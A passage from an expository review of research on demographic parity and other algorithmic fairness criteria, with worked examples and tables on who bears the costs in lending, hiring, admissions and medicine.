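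*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) identifies the best rule for a decision-maker who has accurate probabilities. The paper studies which defendants to detain before trial, but the argument also works for loans. Suppose each repaid loan brings a benefit of 1 and each loan costs c to make. Without a fairness constraint, the lender should approve everyone whose chance of repaying is at least c. Under demographic parity, it should set a separate threshold for each group.

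The proof is short. Parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Whatever that share is, the lender does best by approving the highest scorers in each group. This also holds if the total number of loans is fixed. In the example with evenly spread scores, the cut-offs are 0.68 for Group A and 0.36 for Group B.

The theorem partly answers the objection that parity permits careless selection. A lender that wants its loans repaid, and has good scores for both groups, has no reason to pick weak applicants over strong ones within a group. But to achieve parity, it would refuse someone in Group A with a 60% chance of repaying and approve someone in Group B with a 40% chance. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this conflicts with the principle of holding everyone to the same standard. The conflict can arise even when base rates are equal, because a single cut-off can still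 select the groups at different rates.

*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) considers another criterion, which requires the share of selected people who are qualified to be the same in each group. The best rule under this criterion may select people below a cut-off instead of above it.

### Policies that everyone would reject

A loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if it brings another benefit, such as a more diverse student body. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) examines when a fairness constraint fails even after such benefits are counted. It considers a college with limited places and a group of people who judge its admissions policy. All of them want more graduates, but they place different values, from zero upwards, on admitting students from an underrepresented group. A policy is strongly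 Pareto dominated if there is another policy, within the limit on places, that all of these people prefer.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that any policy that is not dominated must use a cut-off for each group. They also show that several causal fairness criteria, which compare what would happen under different decisions or if a person's race were different, almost always produce dominated policies, as does ordinary equalized odds. In their simulated college with 100,000 applicants, each constrained policy they tested produced fewer graduates and less diversity than some available alternative. Two of the criteria required the college to admit everybody with the same probability, whatever their test scores.

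The theorem does not cover demographic parity, and the proof suggests why. Equalized odds sets two conditions, one for qualified people and one for unqualified people. Once the college has chosen cut-offs that satisfy one condition and fill its places, it has nothing left to adjust, so the other condition will hold only by coincidence. Demographic parity sets only one condition, so suitable cut-offs normally exist.

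Whether parity is dominated depends on which group it helps. With the evenly spread scores, the two groups' cut-offs under parity differ by 32 points, so parity is the best policy for a lender willing to accept a repayment chance that much lower to approve someone from Group B. Someone who cares a lot about Group B's access to credit might therefore accept the policy, although someone who cares only about repayment would reject it. If Group B had the higher selection rate under a single cut-off, parity would reduce both repayment and Group B's share of the loans, so everyone in Nilforoshan and colleagues' range would reject it.

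### How capacity changes the loss

Theorem 1 compares parity with a rule that approves exactly the 900 people who would repay. If a lender has money for more or fewer loans, it is natural to compare parity with the best rule that makes the same number of loans. Precision, the share of selected people who are qualified, is a useful measure for this comparison.

| Loans | Best precision | Best precision under parity | Precision lost | Accuracy lost |
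|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 750 | 100% | 90% | 10 points | 7.5 points |
| 900 | 100% | 83.3% | 16.7 points | 15 points |
| 1,050 | 85.7% | 78.6% | 7.1 points | 7.5 points |
| 1,200 | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 0 points |

With 600 loans, the lender can approve 300 qualified people in each group. With 1,200, it can approve every qualified person in both groups, and the other 300 loans must go to unqualified people. The loss is largest at 900 loans, where an unconstrained lender could approve all the qualified applicants and nobody else.

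The zero in the top row needs careful interpretation. A lender that can afford 900 loans but makes only 600 to equalise its approval rates is levelling down, because it refuses 300 qualified people in Group A and helps nobody in Group B.

The pattern also depends on the predictor. A perfect predictor rates all qualified people as equally safe, so a lender with few loans to make can divide them equally between the groups without losing precision. With the evenly spread scores, the safest applicants are all in Group A, so parity lowers precision by 15.5 points with 200 loans, 4.6 points with 792 and 1.3 points with 1,600.

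*Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) measures cost in the same way, as the precision lost when the number of selections stays fixed. They argue that earlier studies often confused the effect of selecting different people with the effect of selecting a different number of people. The distinction is useful, but two of their mathematical claims don't fit their definitions.

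They state that for a perfect model, the cost of parity peaks at a selection rate between the two base rates, and that the peak equals the difference between them. In the running example the peak does fall between the base rates, at a selection rate of 45%. But its height is 16.7 points, not 30. The correct formula for two groups is

maximum precision lost = (difference in base rates × share in A × share in B) ÷ overall base rate,

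which gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.45 = 0.167.

They also state that the accuracy lost can be no greater than the share of people who lose a place to someone else. With 900 loans, 150 of the 2,000 applicants lose a loan, which is 7.5%, but accuracy falls by 15 points because each swap can add two errors. Doubling the bound corrects this. They are still right that parity reduces accuracy only slightly when one group is very small, because few people need to swap places.

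### When the labels are biased

All these results measure accuracy against the labels in the data. If those labels are wrong, a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate about the true outcome. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that the equal opportunity constraint does this under fairly broad conditions.

In this model, the groups have equal base rates, and the best possible classifier selects the same share of each group and makes random errors at the same rate in both. The data on Group A are sound. In Group B, some qualified people are missing, some unqualified people may be missing too, and some of the remaining qualified people have a negative label. Chance determines who is affected. The question is whether a program that minimises errors on these data will still find the best classifier.

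Without a constraint, a program trained on biased data may not find the best classifier. Suppose that two thirds of the Group B members whom the best classifier would select are qualified, and that two thirds of Group B's qualified members are missing from the data. Of every nine people the classifier would select, six are qualified and three aren't, but the data contain only two of the six and all of the three. The program therefore makes fewer errors on the data by refusing everyone in Group B.

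Equal opportunity prevents the program from refusing everyone in Group B, because it would then also have to refuse all the qualified people in Group A, where the data clearly show that this is a mistake. The best classifier still passes the test, because the qualified people who remain correctly labelled are a random sample of all the qualified people in Group B. If Group B makes up at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the program recovers that classifier however severe the bias, provided that some correctly labelled qualified people remain.

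Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity is inadequate for this purpose. In their counterexample, half of each group is qualified and the best classifier is perfect, but half of Group B's qualified members are missing from the data. The classifier therefore selects half of Group A but only a third of the Group B members who remain. This violates parity, so the program excludes the classifier.

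But this failure comes from checking parity on a sample with people missing. Parity doesn't need labels, so a lender with a complete list of applicants could check it on that list, where the perfect classifier would pass. If the only problem is wrong labels, nobody is missing from the data, so Blum and Stangl's counterexample doesn't apply, although they say that parity has similar limitations in that case.

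Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give exact conditions for both criteria. When the only problem is wrong labels, the conditions turn out to be identical. Parity and equal opportunity both recover the best classifier if and only if

2 × (Group B's share) × (share of its qualified members mislabelled) × (1 − e) < 1 − 2e,

where e is the best classifier's error rate. With groups of equal size and an error rate of 10%, both criteria work as long as fewer than 89% of Group B's qualified members have the wrong label.

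When the dataset is also missing people, equal opportunity succeeds in more cases than parity. Sharma and Deshpande's conditions for parity hold in Blum and Stangl's counterexample, which suggests that Sharma and Deshpande check parity on the full population. Even so, their formulas imply that equal opportunity succeeds whenever parity does, and sometimes when parity fails. For example, equal opportunity succeeds and parity fails when the groups are equal in size, the best classifier is wrong 30% of the time, and the dataset is missing 90% of Group B's qualified members.

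The assumption of equal base rates matters more. The table shows the share of decisions that are wrong about the true outcome in three versions of the lender's problem, each with 1,000 applicants per group. In all three, 600 members of Group A are qualified and the records show this correctly. The features perfectly separate qualified from unqualified people, but any wrong labels in Group B are given to qualified members at random.

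| Qualified in Group B | Recorded as qualified | No constraint | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 450 | 150 | 22.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| 300 | 300 | 0% | 15% | 0% |

When the groups are equally qualified, parity completely corrects the bias in the labels. In the middle row, the groups are not equally qualified and parity overcorrects, but it still makes a third as many mistakes as a program with no constraint. In the bottom row, the labels are right and parity only reduces accuracy. Equal opportunity gets all three cases right because it doesn't require equal selection rates.

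Equal opportunity has that perfect record because the mislabelling is random. If Kamiran and Calders's employment bureau labelled every qualified woman who applied for a board position as unsuitable, a classifier could reject all of them and still satisfy equal opportunity on those labels.

Sharma and Deshpande acknowledge that such simple models of bias can't fully represent real data. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that formal fairness criteria can't generally solve the problem of biased labels. They recommend finding a better label instead. For example, a court could predict arrests for violent crimes instead of minor drug offences, since researchers believe that police record violent crimes more evenly across racial groups.

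## Models of who bears the cost

In the theorems on accuracy, wrongly refusing a borrower is the same mistake whether the borrower is in Group A or Group B. Simple models that separate the two errors can show when demographic parity harms qualified members of the disadvantaged group and when it harms only other people.

### When nobody in the disadvantaged group loses

Suppose a lender keeps its scores unchanged and reaches parity by lowering Group B's cut-off. Everyone in Group B who was above the old cut-off is also above the new one, so nobody in that group loses a loan. This holds even if the lender also raises Group A's cut-off. If the lender has a perfect predictor and money for 900 loans, parity makes it turn away 150 qualified people, all in Group A.

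A profit-seeking lender will lower Group B's cut-off to meet parity. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, prove that parity never reduces lending to the disadvantaged group if the lender would otherwise approve a smaller share of that group than of the other. Profit from each group rises with the approval rate until it reaches the rate the lender would choose without parity, then falls. The most profitable common rate therefore lies between the rates the lender would choose for the two groups without parity, so it can't be below the one for Group B.

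Equal opportunity can harm qualified members of a disadvantaged group in cases where demographic parity would not. Suppose a single cut-off approves a smaller share of Group B than of Group A, but approves 90% of Group B's qualified members and only 80% of Group A's. To equalise those two rates, the lender may raise Group B's cut-off and refuse qualified people whom parity would not have refused. Liu and colleagues attribute this to large inequalities within the disadvantaged group.

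The guarantee for parity requires that Group B start with the lower selection rate and that the lender use the same scores as before, with a separate cut-off for each group. A group-blind lender can't adjust one group's cut-off alone, so when it tries to reach parity, qualified members of Group B may lose loans they would otherwise have received.

### Careless selection

The careless lender described earlier, which fills Group B's 450 places at random, lends to only about 135 of the group's 300 qualified members. Whether demographic parity caused the other 165 to miss out depends on what the lender would have done without it.

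If the lender used to check Group B's applications carefully and approved all 300 qualified applicants, replacing the checks with a lottery denies loans to 165 of them. But if the lender knows only that 30% of the group would repay, it would probably have lent to nobody in the group. In that case, parity gives loans to 135 qualified people who would otherwise have had none, and to 315 people who will default. More generally, a lottery makes qualified people worse off on average only if the old rule approved a larger share of them than the lottery selects.

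This kind of harm needs a decision-maker who is hostile or indifferent, or one who finds it expensive to learn about Group B.

### Higher need

The disadvantaged group usually has the lower selection rate in lending, but it may have the higher one in medicine, because poverty and pollution make people ill. Suppose a clinic has a perfect test and 900 courses of a treatment, which 600 of 1,000 people in the disadvantaged group and 300 of 1,000 in the other group need. Without a constraint, the clinic treats everyone in need. Under demographic parity, it gives 450 courses to each group, which leaves 150 people in the disadvantaged group without the treatment they need and treats 150 healthy people in the other.

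This harm depends on capacity as well as need. With 1,200 courses, the clinic could treat 60% of each group. Everyone in need would get treatment, but so would 300 people who didn't need it.

A similar problem can arise when the disadvantaged group gains less from selection on average. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) considers a university where some talented applicants from poor families would benefit more than anyone else. The benefit of a place ranges evenly from 0.2 to 1 in the disadvantaged group and from 0.5 to 0.8 in the other, so the averages are 0.60 and 0.65. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the university has places for a quarter of all applicants. If it selects the people who would benefit most, it admits about 32% of the disadvantaged group and 18% of the other. Parity would require it to admit 25% of each group,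 replacing some disadvantaged applicants with members of the other group who would benefit less.

This calculation gives no extra weight to people who are already badly off. Chen and colleagues add that weight through a measure of social welfare with an adjustable parameter, α. At α = 0, the measure adds up everyone's welfare, and higher values give more priority to the worst off. As α rises, the best policy moves places to the disadvantaged group. That policy satisfies parity only at the value of α, if any, at which the two groups' selection rates are equal. Someone who defends parity because it improves welfare is therefore committed to a particular view of how much priority the worst off should have.

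In another of their scenarios, selection can do harm, as when a borrower defaults on a mortgage and loses their home. The benefit of a loan is spread evenly from −0.5 to 1 across the disadvantaged group, so a loan would hurt a third of its members. If the lender approves 80% of all applicants, parity means approving 80% of this group, and 13% of the group would get loans that hurt them. Giving more priority to the worst off doesn't justify this, because the best policy never selects more than two thirds of the group, even at very high values of α.

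### Levelling down

Parity requires the two groups' selection rates to be equal but does not set their level, so a lender can satisfy it by approving everybody or nobody. The table shows four ways to satisfy it in the running example, assuming the lender has a perfect predictor and no limit on the number of loans.

| Approval rate in both groups | Qualified people refused in Group A | Qualified people refused in Group B | Unqualified people approved in Group B | Accuracy |
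|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 300 | 85% |
| 45% | 150 | 0 | 150 | 85% |
| 30% | 300 | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| 15% | 450 | 150 | 0 | 70% |

The first three rules are equally accurate, so accuracy and the parity gap give an engineer no reason to prefer one of them. But the 60% rule refuses no qualified person, while the 30% rule levels down. At 15%, qualified members of Group B are refused too.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that levelling down is common because engineers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the fairness criterion. Changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least, so the model approves more borderline people in one group and fewer in the other. Raising the disadvantaged group all the way to the other group's rate would reduce accuracy more, because it would mean reversing decisions the model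 is confident about.

They demonstrated this with the standard examples from two software toolkits. With Fairlearn, they used the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues to enforce parity on US census data. With IBM's AI Fairness 360, they reweighed German credit data. Both times, parity came partly from better results for women and partly from worse results for men.

Whether this counts as levelling down depends on whether capacity is limited. Mittelstadt and colleagues say they are concerned with losses to the advantaged group that don't cause the other group's gains. If a lender has a fixed budget, every loan it gives to a woman is one it can't give to a man, so the men's loss makes the women's gain possible. The criticism is stronger where no such limit applies. In their hypothetical example, a hospital improves its detection of lung cancer risk in Black patients as far as it can,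 then closes the remaining gap by missing more cases in white patients, which helps nobody.

In both toolkit examples, the disadvantaged group gained. Mittelstadt and colleagues identify two situations in which it might not:

- Developers may fail to test their models on fresh data. A narrower gap may then mean only that the model has become worse for everybody. They cite a study of computer vision by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate of every group. Those methods aimed at equal error rates, not parity.
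- The model may be unable to tell which group a person belongs to. It then can't change the decisions for one group without also changing them for the other.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that a stricter fairness constraint can hurt both groups. They study support vector machines, classifiers that draw one straight boundary between approvals and refusals, and measure a group's welfare by the number of its members approved. Whenever the constraint affects the result, some further tightening helps neither group, and in some cases it hurts both. For example, if one group's loan approval rate fell from 50% to 40% and the other's from 30% to 25%, the gap would narrow from 20 points to 15, but both groups would get fewer loans.

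This can't happen if the total number of approvals is fixed, because any approval one group loses goes to the other. It also can't happen to a disadvantaged group if the lender can lower that group's cut-off separately. The welfare measure is crude too, since it counts a loan to someone who will default as a benefit. Still, Hu and Chen show that a smaller gap is not by itself evidence that anyone is better off.

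Mittelstadt and colleagues object that fairness reports usually give only the gap between groups, which hides who gained and who lost. They propose replacing the requirement of equal rates with a minimum rate for every group. A lender required to approve at least 45% of Group B could meet the requirement without refusing anyone in Group A, if it had enough money to make the extra loans.

### Costly search

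*Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh, 2025) studies parity in a model where an employer with a limited number of jobs interviews candidates one at a time. The employer knows roughly how good each candidate is likely to be and must pay for an interview to learn more.

Without a constraint, the best strategy gives each candidate an index σ, defined by

expected value of max(v − σ, 0) = c,

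where v is the candidate's value to the employer and c the cost of the interview. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and an interview costs 2. Then 0.5 × (10 − σ) = 2, so σ = 6. An employer with one job should interview this candidate only if it hasn't already found someone worth more than 6. It starts with the highest index and works down.

To hire equal numbers from two groups on average, the employer adds a fixed bonus to the value of every candidate in one group and subtracts the same amount in the other, which keeps the order of candidates within each group. If the rule instead requires equal numbers of interviews, the employer's best strategy is to adjust the interview costs. The employer might then interview a weaker candidate before a stronger one in the same group because the weaker candidate's interview is cheaper.

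Aminian and colleagues simulated a search among 60 candidates, half from each group. The groups were equally good, but interviews and other signals understated the quality of minority candidates. When minority candidates appeared to have 70% of their true value and the employer had 20 jobs to fill, an unconstrained search hired on average ten more people from the majority than from the minority. Parity closed this gap and reduced the value of the search, as the employer perceived it, by less than 6%. It increased the value of the search as measured by the candidates' true quality.

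If the employer is severely biased, parity may lead it to leave jobs empty. Suppose the employer sees hiring one more majority candidate as a gain of 4 and hiring one more minority candidate as a loss of 5. Under parity it must hire both or neither, and it hires neither because hiring both looks like a net loss of 1. The majority candidate loses a job, and the minority candidate, who may be just as good, still isn't hired, as would have happened without parity. Aminian and colleagues suggest a quota below one half for such cases.

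The gain in true quality depends on the assumption that the groups are equally good and the signals are biased. If the signals were accurate and the groups differed, the same constraint would make the employer pass over better candidates.

### Loans that borrowers can't repay

A loan can harm the person who gets it. Liu and colleagues model this by giving each person a credit score that determines their chance of repaying. The score rises if they repay a loan and falls if they default. It stays the same if the lender refuses them. The average change in a group's score is the sum, over all scores x, of

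(share of the group with score x) × (chance of approval at x) × (expected change at x).

A lender that starts with its safest applicants raises the group's average credit score at first. As it approves riskier people, the average gain peaks, shrinks and eventually becomes a loss. Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve.

In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. The table applies these figures to the 1,000 members of Group B in the running example, assuming the lender predicts repayment perfectly.

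| Loans to Group B | Repaid | Defaulted | Average change in score, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 0 | +22.5 |
| 450 | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| 600 | 300 | 300 | −22.5 |

Liu and colleagues assume that a default hurts the lender more, relative to the benefit of repayment, than it hurts the borrower. This is plausible because a lender can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. Under this assumption, a lender that simply maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. Parity can do so if two conditions hold:

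1. The rate at which the lender would freely approve Group A is high enough to lower Group B's average if applied there.
2. Group B is a small enough share of the applicants.

The second condition matters because a lender with few applicants in Group B earns most of its profit from Group A, so it will set the common approval rate to suit that group. Suppose there are 1,800 applicants in Group A and 200 in Group B, with the usual base rates of 60% and 30%. Between those two rates, each extra percentage point of approvals adds 18 people in Group A who will repay and 2 in Group B who won't. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender still profits from each extra point. It therefore approves 60% of both groups, and Group B's average score falls by 22.5 points.

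If a default costs the lender ten times what a repaid loan earns, the lender would lose more on the 2 defaults than it would earn on the 18 repaid loans, so it stops at 30%. Group B's average score rises by 22.5 points, just as it would without parity. The harm falls instead on Group A, where the lender refuses 540 qualified people.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation based on a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, divided into black and white borrowers. Demographic parity lowered the black group's average score when a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, but not when it cost ten times the profit. Neither profit maximisation nor equal opportunity lowered the average at either ratio. This isn't a general ranking, because they also found settings in which parity helps the disadvantaged group and equal opportunity harms it.

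This is good evidence that parity can hurt a disadvantaged group, but not that it hurts the group's qualified members. Everyone who repays a loan gains 75 points, and parity gives loans to at least as many of these people as before. The group's average score falls because of borrowers who default. Qualified members would suffer only indirectly, for example if lenders later judged them by their group's record. In the model, being refused a loan also doesn't lower a person's score, so a qualified applicant who is refused only misses a gain.

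The case for parity is stronger if the lender underestimates how likely Group B is to repay, because without a constraint it then lends the group too little. Liu and colleagues also describe a more direct policy, which raises the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible within a limit on lost profit. This policy would avoid most harmful loans, but only if someone can reliably predict how a loan will change a borrower's score.

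### Easier standards and the incentive to qualify

People may prepare differently if they expect a different standard. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, built the classic model of this effect. It has four steps:

1. Each worker decides whether to make an investment, such as studying hard, that qualifies them for a better job. The cost varies from person to person, but in the same way in both groups.
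2. An employer sees each worker's group and test result, but not whether they are qualified.
3. The employer promotes workers whose results meet a standard. The standard is stricter for a group whose members it thinks are less often qualified.
4. In equilibrium, the employer's beliefs about each group turn out to be correct.

A worker invests if the cost is no more than

value of promotion × (chance of promotion if qualified − chance if unqualified).

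A stereotype can therefore be self-fulfilling. If employers believe that nobody in Group B is qualified, they promote nobody from it, and its members have no reason to invest in becoming qualified.

Coate and Loury then add a rule to their model that employers must promote the same share of each group. This can break the cycle, because members of Group B now have something to gain by investing. But an employer that still expects them to be less qualified will lower the standard for them to meet the requirement. If unqualified members can win promotion easily enough, fewer of them invest, and the employer's low opinion of the group remains correct. Coate and Loury say that such employers "patronize" the disadvantaged group.

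A numerical example shows that such an outcome can last. Suppose a promotion is worth $20,000, workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly between $0 and $12,500, and a test passes 80% of qualified workers and 30% of unqualified ones. The employer promotes everyone who passes and, in Group B, a random quarter of those who fail.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of promotion if qualified | 80% | 85% |
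| Chance of promotion if unqualified | 30% | 47.5% |
| Expected gain from qualifying | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| Share of workers who qualify | 80% | 60% |
| Share of workers promoted | 70% | 70% |
| Share of promoted workers who are qualified | 91% | 73% |

Parity holds in this outcome, and the employer is right that Group B is less qualified, even though the groups started out identical. No worker would do better by changing their decision, and neither would the employer if the groups are equal in size and promoting an unqualified worker costs it 1.2 times what it earns from promoting a qualified one. If the employer instead promoted only those who passed, 80% of both groups would qualify, and parity would still hold in this better outcome.

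In the bad outcome, qualified members of Group B have a better chance of promotion than qualified members of Group A. But the bad outcome still harms Group B, because a fifth of the group doesn't qualify but would have done so under the better outcome. It may also harm the group's qualified members, if colleagues or later employers know that a promoted worker from Group B is less likely to be qualified.

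Coate and Loury found that equal promotion rates must eliminate the stereotype under some conditions, but that under others, which they consider equally plausible, the stereotype can survive or get worse. They suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than making employers promote them.

Komiyama and Shimao (2018), in *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, adapt the model to classifiers. They confirm that parity can leave one group less qualified, and show that using the same cut-off for everybody can also do so if the score is less informative about one group. Equalized odds avoids this, because investing then raises everyone's chances equally. In the example above, it would forbid the employer from giving unqualified workers a 47.5% chance in one group and 30% in the other. But when Komiyama and Shimao applied the model to real data, all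 three policies tended to reduce total welfare compared with no intervention, and equalized odds reduced it most.

The bad outcome is less likely when candidates have to compete. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) models a decision-maker who selects a fixed share of candidates, each of whom chooses how much effort to make. Parity reserves places for the disadvantaged group, but its members still have to compete with one another for them. When the reward for selection is large, parity usually raises the average effort of the group that was under-represented and lowers that of the other. In some cases, parity also improves the overall quality of the people selected.

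This differs from Coate and Loury's result partly because the disadvantage has a different cause in each model. In Coate and Loury's model, identical groups diverge because of employers' beliefs. Emelianov and colleagues assume that effort may really be harder for one group, for example because its members can't afford preparatory courses, and that there is only one equilibrium. Parity then makes success more attainable for people who had been competing at a disadvantage.

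A laboratory experiment also gives some reason to doubt the pessimistic case. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the good outcome. Where theory predicted the patronising outcome, participants invested more than expected. Carlin, Kidd and Pot attribute this to a certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure result. But the participants didn't have to spend years acquiring a skill, so real workers may respond differently.

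### Parity only at the start of a career

A temporary constraint might produce lasting equality. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) divides the labour market into temporary entry-level jobs and permanent ones. Employers must satisfy parity when they hire for entry-level jobs, but they can choose freely for permanent jobs, looking at each worker's record.

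The two groups have the same distribution of ability, but one starts with a worse reputation, meaning that fewer of its members have done well at work. This makes education and training more expensive for the next generation, who have less access to resources. Parity interrupts the cycle in stages:

1. Employers set a lower investment standard for the disadvantaged group, to allow for its higher costs, and hire the same share of both groups.
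2. The people hired from each group are equally able, so more members of the disadvantaged group build good records.
3. The group's reputation improves, which lowers the cost of investing for its younger members.
4. The standards for the two groups converge until employers would hire equal shares without the rule.

Hu and Chen prove that the market settles into a state where both groups have the same reputation. The lower standard doesn't have the effect Coate and Loury feared, because employers here can observe how much a worker has invested. Someone who invests less than their group's standard doesn't get the job, whereas in Coate and Loury's model an unqualified worker might pass the test by luck.

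Under the further condition that employers want more skilled workers than they can find, so that new ones don't push down wages, nobody ends up worse off than with group-blind hiring or hiring based on stereotypes. Qualified members of the disadvantaged group whom employers had overlooked then get skilled jobs. According to Hu and Chen, members of the advantaged group who miss out on entry-level jobs under parity would not have held skilled jobs in the long run. They would presumably still lose the entry-level wage. If demand for skilled workers were limited, the proof that nobody loses would no longer apply, though the groups would still converge.

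The result also depends heavily on the groups having equal ability and on a group's reputation affecting its members' costs. If people in the disadvantaged group face high costs for some other reason, such as poor local schools, their group's success at work may do little to lower those costs. The gap could then return when the rule ends.

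## Experiments on credit, income and admissions data

Economic models show how demographic parity could hurt qualified members of a disadvantaged group, but not how often it does. To investigate this, researchers can train classifiers with and without parity on existing records of borrowers, students or workers, then compare their decisions. These experiments measure losses in profit and accuracy fairly well. They provide weaker evidence about who is harmed, because researchers have seldom checked whether the people accepted without parity but rejected with it were qualified.

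### Profit from credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested five lending rules on the 2003 US credit scores that Liu and colleagues later used in their simulation. The scores run from 300 to 850 and cover four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white. A person counts as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

To calculate profit, they assumed that a loan is worth making if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. They took this figure from a credit score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, at which 18% of people default on some account. This threshold implies that a default costs the lender about 4.6 times what a repaid loan earns. For example, if a repaid loan earns $18 and a default costs $82, the lender breaks even when 82 of 100 borrowers repay.

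| Rule | Cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | One for each group, at the score where 82% of its members repay | 100% |
| Race-blind | One for everybody, at the score where 82% of people repay | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One for each group, approving the same share of its non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two for each group, with a lottery for people between them | 80.2% |
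| Demographic parity | One for each group, approving the same share of its members | 69.8% |

Parity reduced profit by 30.2%, about four times the reduction under equal opportunity. The losses fell on the lender and on creditworthy people in the groups whose cut-off went up, not on qualified Black borrowers. Under the two most profitable rules, Black people who wouldn't default had a much harder time getting a loan than people in other groups who wouldn't default, but parity reversed this.

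Equalized odds, one of the criteria Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, also had a drawback for qualified people. Credit scores predicted default best for white borrowers, but a lender following the rule can't benefit from that extra accuracy. The lender therefore became more cautious, and non-defaulters in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

The profit figures are illustrative, and a real lender's losses under parity could be quite different. The figures are based on the chance of defaulting on at least one account, which was 18% at a score of 620, while the chance of defaulting on a particular new loan was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it brings out the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds.

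Profit is also much more sensitive than accuracy. Suppose a lender with 2,000 applicants makes 900 loans, and 90 of the borrowers default. If it gains $18 on each repaid loan and loses $82 on each default, its profit is $7,200. If parity makes it lend to 18 applicants who will default instead of 18 who would repay, accuracy falls by only 1.8 percentage points, but profit falls by a quarter, to $5,400. A small loss of accuracy in one study may therefore be consistent with a large loss of profit in another.

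### How group-blind classifiers can harm women

Hardt and colleagues gave each group its own cut-off, which may be illegal in lending and hiring. Many engineers instead use the sensitive attribute only during training, producing a group-blind classifier. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show in *Does mitigating ML’s impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that this can hurt some of the people it should help. A classifier that doesn't use gender as an input can raise women's selection rate only by rewarding traits that are more common among women, so women who lack those traits may lose their places.

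Their simplest demonstration uses artificial hiring records for 2,000 people, about half of them women. The employer cared only about experience. An applicant with 9 years had about a 5% chance of being hired, and one with 11 years had about an 88% chance. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so the employer hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which did not affect hiring.

An ordinary classifier trained on these records was 96% accurate, with an impact ratio of 0.26. Lipton and colleagues then applied a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits the correlation between sex and the classifier's score. The ratio rose to 1.05, meaning women were hired at a slightly higher rate than men, and accuracy fell to 74%. The new classifier raised applicants' scores for long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the ordinary classifier would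 have hired. It also hired some long-haired men with too little experience.

Those women were qualified, since someone with 12 years of experience had a 99% chance of getting the job in the example. The example is the clearest demonstration that training towards parity can harm qualified members of the disadvantaged group, although its data are invented and few employers would record hair length.

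Most of the accuracy was lost because men and women differ so much in experience, and had little to do with hair. The formulas that generated the records imply that even the best pair of separate cut-offs for men and women would be only about 80% accurate at parity. Hiding sex from the classifier lowered accuracy by roughly another 6 points. With separate cut-offs, however, every woman whom the ordinary classifier hired would still have been hired.

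Lipton and colleagues also used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Faculty had judged whether each applicant was above the bar, and the admission rates for men and women were within one percentage point of each other. To imitate past discrimination, the researchers changed the labels of a quarter of the admitted women to "reject". They trained classifiers on half the applications and tested them on the other half.

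The other features, such as country, research interests and test scores, gave only weak clues to an applicant's sex. Shown one man and one woman at random, a model trained to tell them apart would have been right 59% of the time. Even so, the parity method made use of these clues:

- It raised the impact ratio from 0.71 to 0.78, the highest it could reach on these data.
- It rejected 43 students whom the ordinary classifier would have admitted. Of these, 38 were men and 5 were women.
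- All five women had features more typical of the male applicants.

Separate cut-offs gave a slightly better ratio at the same accuracy, and could bring it to about 1 with a further loss of less than one point of accuracy.

Five women is a small number in a test set of about 4,500 people, and the students whose decisions changed were mostly close to the cut-off. Lipton and colleagues don't report whether faculty had judged these five to be above the bar, though they could have checked the original labels. The result is striking because the set-up favoured parity. Men and women had actually been admitted at nearly equal rates, and only women's labels were wrong, so equal rates were close to the right answer. The method still turned away women whom a classifier trained on the biased labels would have admitted.

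Lipton and colleagues point out that if the other features reveal sex completely, a classifier that doesn't use sex can still reproduce any pair of separate cut-offs for men and women. Hiding the attribute then changes the form of the rule but not its effect. They also note that an engineer who has to reach parity without using sex has an incentive to add features that reveal it, even if those features carry no information about ability.

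### Why atypical applicants face a higher bar

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) prove in *Fairness May Backfire* that the hair-length example is not just a flaw in one training method. They study the best possible classifiers, with unlimited data, so their results don't depend on how an engineer trains the model.

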